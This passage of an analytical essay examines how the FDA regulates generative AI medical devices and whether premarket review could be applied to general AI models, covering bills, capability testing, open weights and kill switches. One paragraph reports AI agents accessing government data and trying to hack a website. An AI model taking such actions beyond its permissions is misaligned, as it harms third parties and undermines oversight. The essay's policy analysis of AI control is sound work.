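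For the software checks, the maker must describe every function that delivers the therapy. Akili could describe the rule that sets the game's difficulty. The maker of a chatbot can describe the chatbot's instructions, filters and emergency procedure, but the therapy consists of its replies, which nobody can list in advance.

Verification is also harder, because it means checking a program against its specification, and a requirement such as "responds appropriately to distress" can't be checked until somebody defines "appropriately". *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) criticises the FDA for asking how to test generative devices without first discussing how makers should write the requirements they test against. A maker can analyse the hazards but may not know how to control each one. The FDA's own staff left open how to control two of the three hazards on their 2025 slides.

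A chatbot maker could print all five required items on the label, but the chatbot might contradict them. For example, the label could warn that the chatbot does not replace medication, while the chatbot tells a patient that they sound well enough to stop taking it. The label must also state a minimum operating system, but for a chatbot the version of the foundation model matters most, and patients usually can't see or choose it.

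So a chatbot could satisfy the wording of most of these controls. But they would give much less assurance than they do for the game, because they depend on the maker being able to describe the treatment and on the treatment staying as described.

### What the advisory committee heard in 2024 and 2025

The FDA took these problems to the first two meetings of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts. The first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, dealt with generative AI in all kinds of devices. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted to know when a provider had used AI, and that the training data can be so large that even developers may not know everything about their models.

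Members disagreed about who should be accountable. RAPS reported that some thought responsibility might lie with manufacturers or with the health systems that use the products, while a few questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, argued that local governance probably matters more than national governance because "value sets are often local". He also warned that because such products seem humanlike, they give users an impression of real intelligence, whether or not they have it.

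Local governance suits a tool that a hospital buys and its staff can monitor, but it offers little to someone talking to a chatbot at home. At the second meeting, on 6 November 2025, the FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription product for adults with major depressive disorder, built on a large language model (a generative model that produces text). The hypothetical patient had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software. The FDA's questions to the committee included a version described as a "standalone" treatment for people aged 22 and older who were not in therapy. EndeavorRx's label, by contrast, must say that the game is not a standalone treatment.

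Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) reports that the committee made recommendations on evidence before sale, monitoring after sale, labelling and how to fit these chatbots into clinical care. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI* reports that experts also called for the FDA to distinguish prescription products with clinical oversight from those that people buy directly. Akili's argument for selling its game over the counter would be much weaker for a chatbot, because a clinician may be the only person who would notice a patient getting worse.

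The experts also wanted a clearer boundary between medical devices and wellness products. Currently, a company that promises "emotional support" may avoid review, while one that claims to treat depression needs clinical evidence, even though a depressed person might use both products in the same way. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. According to a study that MedTech Dive cites, nearly a quarter of people who use large language models have used one for mental health.

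### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health tried to take a therapy chatbot through the FDA but gave up. The company launched its chatbot on Facebook Messenger in 2017, offering conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In 2021 the FDA gave its planned treatment for postpartum depression a breakthrough designation, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it doesn't allow a company to sell the product. The app that people used was a separate, non-prescription product, and the company closed it on 30 June 2025.

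Alison Darcy, the founder, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, according to Aguilar's (2025) *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT. She also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it, as summarised in STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025).

This is a problem for makers because evidence applies to the version they tested, and newer models may make that version look dated by the time the trial and review are over. Meanwhile, patients can talk to those newer models through general chatbots that no device regulator has reviewed.

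Darcy's account is a founder's explanation of why her own company stopped, and authorisation might not have saved it. Akili had authorisation and still struggled to find paying customers. The route was also open to software for postpartum depression. Scott lists an authorised product, MamaLift Plus, although the FDA does not count it as an AI device.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

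In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced what it called the first cleared medical software to use large language models that talk to patients, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Three months later a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device.

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281) to help adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician enters a treatment plan with a starting dose, a maximum dose and rules for changing the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing or talking to the "UpDoc Agent", and the software calculates the next dose from the plan.

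The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service". Neither it nor the company's own summary mentions generative AI or language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* concludes that a language model probably handles the conversation and passes structured facts to a fixed clinical protocol.

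If that is right, the two statements are compatible, because the FDA has cleared a product whose maker says it uses a language model to talk to patients but has not authorised one in which a generative model decides on the treatment. The spokesperson was therefore correct, unless "generative AI-enabled" covers any device that contains a generative model.

The FDA cleared UpDoc with very little new evidence. Its predicate was an older insulin calculator called d-Nav, and both products belong to a device type named after calculators of lung function. The submission included software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but "No clinical testing was performed", according to the summary that the FDA published with its clearance letter.

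This is reasonable because the fixed protocol limits what the conversation can do. If the agent mishears a blood sugar of 115 as 150, the software may calculate correctly from the wrong number and raise the dose. But by default it can change a dose by at most 20%, so 30 units could rise to no more than 36 in one step. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells them to seek medical attention. A reviewer can estimate the worst case without understanding the language model, much as with the staircase in EndeavorRx. In a therapy chatbot, the conversation is the treatment, so there is no separate dose calculation to limit the effect of an error.

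The FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. It covers new default values, insulin products, dosing features, screen layouts, languages and ways of entering data. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same dose, and must pass all of its tests. The published list does not include a new language model, so UpDoc would presumably have to decide under the ordinary rules whether replacing the model needed a new 510(k).

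### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. On the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says it is not proposing any policy change and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal authority.

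The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. It may give information, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports these examples from the paper:

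| | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge an output by its practical effect, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a firm instruction less directive. It would assess the paths a conversation could realistically take. It would also count excessive caution as a risk, because a chatbot that tells every user to go to hospital causes harm.

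The grid deals sensibly with conversations whose purpose shifts, because a maker could not base its product's position on the grid on the product's mildest use. But makers can't yet work out from the grid what to submit. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to classes I to III, or which generative functions count as devices.

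### Testing a chatbot like a doctor

The FDA is considering a two-stage "competency-based approach" for generative devices, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The approach is similar to that of medical schools, which cannot test a doctor on every patient the doctor will meet, so they test a sample of skills and then supervise practice.

The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the product through large sets of test cases without real patients. The FDA proposes ten elements in four groups. The examples in the last column are invented.

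| Group | What testers would check | Example for a therapy chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | A user hints at suicide over several messages |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, handling numbers, communicating clearly | A user's low mood could come from a thyroid problem |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers, equal performance across groups | The same worry in three dialects |
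| Agentic skills | Planning and using tools safely | The chatbot asks a person before it cancels an appointment |

Makers would have to test the finished product as patients will use it, not just the foundation model. The people who grade the answers should be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The FDA would expect the same independence if another language model did the grading.

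Benchmarks are a good way to make up for the shortage of crises in clinical trials. A tester can simulate 3,000 crises, and if the chatbot handles every one well, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate falls from 22% to about 0.1%. That limit applies only to crises like the simulated ones. Testers write messages that they recognise as signs of a crisis, and real patients' messages may be less clear.

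The second stage, clinical confirmation, is meant to fill that gap. The FDA lists five methods, in rising order of rigour:

1. The maker runs the product on stored data from real patients.
2. The product runs alongside normal care but staff and patients do not see its output, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge how the product handled real cases.
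5. The maker runs a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA says that not every device would need the fifth method. That makes sense for software that drafts a report on an X-ray, because what the software writes doesn't change the X-ray. But the first two methods work poorly for a therapy chatbot, because a patient's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply. Stored conversations and hidden outputs can therefore test only one reply at a time. Actors can show whether the chatbot behaves safely over a whole session, but they don't have depression, so a maker would still need real patients and a control group to find out whether the chatbot treats it.

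### When the supplier changes the model

Other companies control only the phone and operating system that EndeavorRx runs on, but they may control most of the treatment that a chatbot provides.

The FDA's rule on new submissions assumes that the maker decides on each change, but the supplier decides when the model is hosted. The maker may learn of a change in advance, on the day it takes effect, or only when replies start to look different. The FDA asks in the discussion paper how makers should detect and assess such changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms, according to Covington.

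The simplest protection is a contract that lets the maker stay on one version and requires notice of any change. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, advises makers to negotiate both now. This gives the maker time, but a supplier may eventually stop offering the old version, which would force the maker to move to a new one or withdraw its product. A maker that runs an openly available model on its own computers avoids this problem but must maintain the model itself.

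Innolitics has also proposed running the same tests every night to catch unannounced changes. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe replies to 1% of 200 test messages, and a new model raises that to 3%. If the maker investigates whenever it sees six or more unsafe replies in a night, it has about a 56% chance of noticing the change on the first night and an 80% chance by the second. It would also have about six false alarms a year. Finding out whether a retuned EndeavorRx still works would take much longer, because it would mean testing hundreds of children.

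Nightly tests are fast because they measure the model's replies rather than whether patients get better. A new model could be just as safe and polite but push patients less to do the uncomfortable exercises that make therapy work, and it might still pass every test.

The same limit applies to what the FDA calls re-benchmarking, in which the maker repeats the tests its product passed before authorisation on the changed version. The FDA is considering a range of requirements for changes, from internal documentation to authorisation in advance. Arnold & Porter reports that a change control plan is one possible mechanism. A plan could name the tests that every new model must pass, but it would be hard to write for a model that does not exist yet, because the FDA expects a limited number of specific changes and adopting whatever model a supplier releases next is not a specific change.

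Device makers may also know too little about the model to assess a change. The FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", in which a supplier would confidentially describe its model to the agency. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to the file without seeing it. The FDA would like the file to include the model's design, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the files that makers of gel capsules submit so that the FDA can review drugs that use the capsules.

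Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. The comparison with capsules is also imperfect, because a drug company can keep buying the same capsule for years, while a file on a language model goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model. The commitment to announce updates may therefore be the most useful part. But suppliers have little reason to make it, since medical products are probably a small part of their business. The FDA asks what would make a voluntary file worthwhile when they have "limited incentive to disclose".

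### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if monitoring is stronger afterwards. Monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of a sample of real conversations, and checks for declining performance.

Innolitics is the most forceful advocate of this trade, which its founder proposed at the 2024 committee meeting. It argues that a study before sale tests one version in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring continues as long as the product is on sale and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics would gain from a rule that brought more companies to market, but its argument should still be judged on its merits.

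Rare harms are generally easier to find by monitoring after sale than in a premarket trial. If a chatbot seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, a trial with 300 users would have only a 14% chance of including a case, so requiring the trial would do little to prevent the harm. Among 50,000 users after sale, there would be about 25 cases, enough for a good monitoring system to find the problem. Some of those 25 people would be harmed before the maker intervened, and how many would depend on how quickly it noticed the problem and acted.

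The argument is much weaker for benefit. Many people with depression improve over a few months anyway, and regression to the mean would add to the apparent gain, so average scores would probably improve even if the chatbot did nothing. A randomised trial can separate that improvement from a real effect, and it is far easier to run before everyone can buy the product. A sensible version of the trade would relax what makers must prove about rare events but still require a controlled trial of benefit.

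The FDA's guidance on benefit and risk already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice, and thinks the ideas about monitoring may require new powers. The FDA can already require surveillance after sale as a special control, but it must still find reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before it authorises a device, and a promise to monitor the device doesn't show that it works.

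An FDA pilot called TEMPO already goes further than the discussion paper. It exempts companies from the requirement for premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Some patients in the US may therefore receive therapy from a generative product under FDA supervision before the agency has authorised any such product.

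The trade also depends on companies being able to afford to keep monitoring their software. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to be "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". Woebot and Akili both show how quickly a company in this business can run into trouble.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies.

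Industry's main concern was predictability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Without these, it argues, small differences in how two companies describe similar products could lead to very different requirements. It also does not want the grid to become, in effect, a new classification system, or the FDA to assume that a product is riskier just because patients use it.

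The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because a general label might suggest humanlike ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This criticism is fair, and close to Elkin's warning in 2024. But the FDA has the better argument on patient-facing products, because patients often can't recognise a bad answer about insulin that a doctor would often recognise.

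Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more FDA oversight of chatbots and AI companions, regardless of how companies market them. That would probably require a change in the law, because the definition of a device depends on its intended use. Ruttenberg (2026), a neuroscientist and autism advocate, objects in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* that the FDA's paper does not mention neurodivergent users at all. The omission matters especially for ADHD products, because a chatbot tested mainly on people without ADHD might misinterpret how users with ADHD write.

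Clinicians and hospitals had set out their positions in earlier consultations:

- After the 2024 committee meeting, the American College of Radiology argued that the FDA needed to update its routes to market for generative AI. The device industry group AdvaMed replied that existing powers were enough, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.
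- In the FDA's 2025 consultation on monitoring AI devices, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for reporting and patients wanted stronger reporting overall, MedTech Dive found.
- The American Hospital Association suggested that a detailed monitoring plan could earn a maker a more streamlined clearance, according to the trade magazine 24x7. This is close to the trade that the FDA raised the following year.

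These groups mostly agree that somebody should monitor the products but disagree about who. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the FDA has not yet published a draft policy. Even if the draft guidance planned for fiscal 2027 arrives on time, final guidance may take much longer, as it did for change control plans after the 2019 discussion paper.

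## Whether device review can be a model for approving general AI systems

Some researchers and politicians want developers of powerful AI systems to get government approval before release, as makers of medical products do. Such a requirement would go far beyond the FDA's ideas about generative devices, because most of these systems have no medical purpose.

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, argued that criminal law and injury lawsuits would not cope with complex algorithms, and that companies should need approval from an agency modelled on the FDA before selling certain kinds. In an earlier abstract with the same title, he proposed letting the agency sort algorithms into regulatory classes, keep them off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective, and impose disclosure rules and limits on use.

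The idea gained support in 2023, when the scientist Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like regime at a congressional hearing. Two detailed studies followed, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* points out that premarket review puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. If the law applies only after harm has occurred, people with few resources have to discover the harm and draw attention to it, often too late to repair it.

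Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* draws on the history of drug law. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and a year later Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. Testing could easily have caught that danger, because the medicine was toxic at ordinary doses. But the worst harms from a general AI model may come from a few unusual uses that testers never try.

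### Drugs, devices and AI models

"An FDA for AI" can mean two quite different things, because the FDA treats drugs and devices differently:

| | New drugs | Devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First tests in people | The company needs the FDA's permission | The company needs permission if the study poses a significant risk |
| Evidence before sale | Usually trials in stages, ending with large controlled ones | Depends on the class, and many 510(k) devices have no clinical trial |
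| Later changes | A new active ingredient makes a new drug | The maker documents small changes and submits larger ones |

Much of the literature on regulating AI as the FDA regulates products takes drugs as its model. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes Tutt's comparison of opaque algorithms to complex drugs. AI Now also concentrated on drugs, where the FDA has considerable influence over industry, according to its *The Food and Drug Administration*. The Ada Lovelace Institute looked at devices and proposed applying the FDA's principles for high-risk devices to foundation models, according to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*. EndeavorRx went through neither drug review nor high-risk device review, since De Novo is for devices of low or moderate risk.

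The comparison with drugs is reasonable in one respect, because people have to test both drugs and AI models in use. Nobody can work out a neural network's behaviour from its parameters, just as chemists cannot predict everything a molecule will do in the body. The Information Professionals Association's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* likens ordinary software tests to checking a drug for impurities while ignoring what the drug itself does. Unlike a drug's active ingredient, though, an AI model doesn't stay the same for decades.

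The device rules handle change better, but the 510(k) route would be a poor template for AI. Comparing each new model only with the last one allows bio-creep, in which small declines in safety add up over successive approvals. If each monthly release could be 10% more useful to an attacker than the one before, the model could be about three times as useful after a year (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). An AI regulator would also need a fixed limit on how useful a model could be to an attacker.

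### US proposals in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law requiring approval for general AI models, but members have proposed several in the past six months. On 23 July 2026, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

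Senate negotiators discussed a stronger bill in September, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. They debated whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

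The White House chose a voluntary approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House presented an executive order and an accord with AI companies on the same day, and that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor who is hired by the developer and cannot stop a release is a much weaker check than an FDA reviewer.

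Three bills now on the table would give the government more power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Lori Trahan |
| Main rule | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
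| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |

Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of tests, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. California already has a transparency law for the most advanced models. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect that how the state implements this law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

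The MONITOR Act most closely resembles FDA approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as, in effect, formalising the Trump administration's current approach, so it may change present practice less than it appears to.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Schiff announced his bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would not take effect for another 18 months.

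Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement in these bills for a developer to prove that its model is useful. Akili had to show a benefit as well as tolerable risks. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and given too little attention to whether systems work. A regulator that measures only risk can set a limit on it, but cannot judge whether a model's benefits justify that risk.

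### The argument, premise by premise

The case for copying device review is seldom set out in full. It might go like this:

1. The product has a bounded purpose.
2. Testers can measure whether it achieves that purpose.
3. The version they test represents the versions people later use.
4. Any harm falls on users, and someone can observe it.
5. The seller controls the product after sale.
6. The regulator can stop people from using it.
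7. Therefore, a review before sale, backed by enforcement afterwards, can provide reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective.

EndeavorRx met most of these conditions fairly well:

| Condition | How far EndeavorRx met it |
| --- | --- |
| Bounded purpose | Fully. The label names a condition, an age range and a type of test |
| Measurable success | Partly. The TOVA is objective, but better scores may not mean better attention in daily life |
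| Representative version | Mostly. The difficulty rule stayed the same, but the FDA required no plan for updates |
| Observable harm to users | Mostly. A parent can see frustration or a seizure, but not a lost benefit |
| Seller's control | Mostly. Akili issues the activation codes and updates, but families use their own phones |
| Power to stop use | Mostly. The FDA can act against one company, which can withdraw the app |

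A general-purpose model can fail every one of them, although some of the failures are easier to repair than others.

### No single purpose

People use the same general model to write code, plan holidays and ask about chest pain. No single trial could establish that it works, because it isn't meant to produce one particular result. The device rules also depend on intended use, and a developer that sells "an assistant" makes no specific claim for a reviewer to test.

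A regulator could approve particular uses instead. The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that the FDA's approach is best suited to these and warns of "potentially intractable challenges" in applying it to the foundation model. A reviewer also needs to know how competent the users are and whether people can choose to avoid the system. *Safe before sale* lists both factors, and both depend on the application. The FDA could clear UpDoc, for example, without judging everything its language model might do, because a fixed protocol limits the change in insulin dose.

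This answer is convincing for medical advice or loan decisions, but it doesn't deal with misuse. A model sold to programmers may also be good at breaking into hospital computers, and no company will apply for permission to sell it for that purpose.

For misuse, the better answer is a capability threshold. The regulator names a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and a developer may not sell a model that has it without specified safeguards. Testers then only have to find out whether the model has that ability, rather than define success across thousands of uses.

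Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 0.3% of attempts. A tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 74% chance of seeing no success (0.997¹⁰⁰). An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success, and one is enough for many cyberattacks. Testers can make more attempts too, but an attacker may have better methods or more time.

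*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that requiring a model to be "proven safe" doesn't define safety. This is a strong objection to judging whether a model is safe in general. The FDA can call a device safe because it weighs that device's risks against its benefits for one use, but there is no agreed way to weigh a million programmers' saved time against one successful attack. The objection is weaker against a threshold test, which checks only for a particular ability. But passing such a test would mean only that testers had not found that ability, which is far less than the reasonable assurance the FDA requires.

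### A model updated every week

If a developer changed its model every week and each version took 156 days to review, the recent average for a 510(k), about 22 versions would be waiting for a decision at any time.

A change control plan could work better here than for the invented ADHD game, because testing a model for dangerous abilities does not require patients. The developer could run the same tests on each version overnight, with an outside body holding the test questions, and release only versions that scored below a fixed limit. Errors would still add up over repeated releases. If every version were slightly over the limit and each test had a 1% chance of missing it, the chance of wrongly releasing at least one version in a year would be about 41%.

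A general model can become more capable without any update, because users can connect it to new tools, write better instructions or let it work for longer. This is a kind of drift, since the way people use the software has changed. A child can't do anything similar with EndeavorRx, which locks after the day's play. A regulator of general models would therefore have to retest those it had already approved, using the best tools available at the time.

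A regulator could also license the developer. Inspectors would examine a company's security, testing and staff, and the company could update its models freely as long as it kept its licence. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot was limited by a statute that requires the agency to judge each device, but Congress could write an AI law without that requirement. A licence would suit weekly updates, but it would be less reliable when a company made a large advance, because careful handling of weaker models is limited evidence that the company can handle a much stronger one.

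Under the SAFE AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that would carry out parts of the act, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. If each model could be only a little more capable than the last, tests of one model would be a better guide to the next. CAISI would first need a reliable way to measure that growth.

### A model used only inside the company

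A device maker has to sell its product to profit from it, but an AI developer can profit from a model without selling it, by having it write code or do research. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this earlier use, when the developer may understand the model least.

The people at risk may also have no connection with the company. In September 2026 Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack an Education website. The owner of such a website is not a user, has not accepted any risk and may not know that an AI system was responsible. In STARS-ADHD, investigators asked about side effects and families could report them, but after an incident like this the developer may be the only party that knows what happened, and it has reasons not to disclose it.

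Drug law is a better model than device review for this case. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it first gives a new drug to people, often years before it can sell the drug. Similarly, the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a model before a company deployed it internally. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give them a reason to prevent such harm.

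The regulator would have to decide when internal use begins. Developers run their models constantly during training to check progress, and a review before each run would halt the work. A practical trigger for review might be the first time a model can reach the internet or change the company's own code without a person approving each step. Earlier runs would still carry some risk, but a model confined to a closed test system can do less damage.

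### A model that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned parameters written earlier as *θ*. Anyone can then download a copy, run it privately and retrain it, which can remove its safeguards. If the FDA found a serious fault in EndeavorRx, Akili could withdraw the app and stop issuing codes. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded.

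A developer could comply with the proposed AI Kill Switch Act for a model on its own servers, but it could not shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

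Review before release matters most when recall is impossible, because it is the last chance to prevent harm. This makes public weights one of the best arguments for premarket review, but it also means the regulator has to get the decision right the first time. The FDA is considering accepting weaker evidence for generative devices in return for later monitoring. A regulator could not do the same for public weights, because nobody could fix the problems found through monitoring.

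A staged release would help. The developer could offer the model through its own servers for six months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results were acceptable. Testers would also have to retrain the model as an attacker would, because hosted use would not reveal what people could do with the weights.

A US agency also has little power over a developer abroad. It could forbid American companies to host or sell an unapproved foreign model, much as the FDA controls imported drugs, but copying a file across a border is far easier than smuggling pills. Premarket approval would therefore work much better for models that run on a few companies' servers than for models anyone can download.

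### Delay, large firms and thin evidence

Some critics of FDA-style approval for general AI systems think it would keep useful products from people and protect large companies from competition. Others think it would let products through on weak evidence while making them look trustworthy.

The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* opposes licensing and premarket approval for AI. There is good evidence from devices that review delays new products. The economist Ariel Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company with a new kind of high-risk device spent about seven months longer in review than the companies that followed it. Small firms were also less likely to be first, which fits the view that they are least able to bear the delay.

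A fixed review cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a review cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of annual revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but nearly three years of Akili's revenue at the 2023 level.

Delay can also reduce safety. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that cybersecurity defenders should get early access to powerful tools, and favours voluntary testing and a rapid response to concrete threats over premarket approval. It also compares approval of tools that generate speech to an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. That argument seems stronger against a review of the opinions a model expresses than against a test of whether the model can break into a computer.

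Lawmakers can limit the burden on small companies. The original FRONTIER Act had lighter duties for smaller developers, and Franklin described its targets as a handful of companies. A small company could still bear the full burden if it built a model advanced enough to face the full rules. In medicine, *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also calls for balancing the interests of large firms and start-ups, and for special ways to evaluate language models.

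AI Now warns that approval could become "check-box certification" and that industry could capture the regulator. The FDA's record lends some support to the first concern, because the agency has accepted limited evidence. It authorised EndeavorRx even though the game did no better than a word game on parents' ratings, cleared both of Akili's later versions without a new controlled trial, and cleared UpDoc without any clinical testing. These decisions were defensible because the products were low-risk or had strict limits, but the same standard would be much too weak for a model that could help thousands of people carry out cyberattacks.

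Both criticisms can be true of the same agency, which may take months to reach a decision and still base it on a small trial. Critics of delay can count days in review and companies that gave up, but nobody can count the harm that refused products would have done. Critics of weak evidence can cite poor trials and the recall of about 5–6% of AI devices, but a recall does not prove that a stricter review would have found the fault. For general AI systems, both sides are extrapolating from medicine, because no country has yet run an approval agency for them long enough to produce results.

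Stern's study found that reviews were considerably shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. An AI regulator could likewise reduce delay, without accepting weaker evidence, by publishing its criteria before developers apply. It would have to keep the test questions secret, or developers could train their models to answer them.
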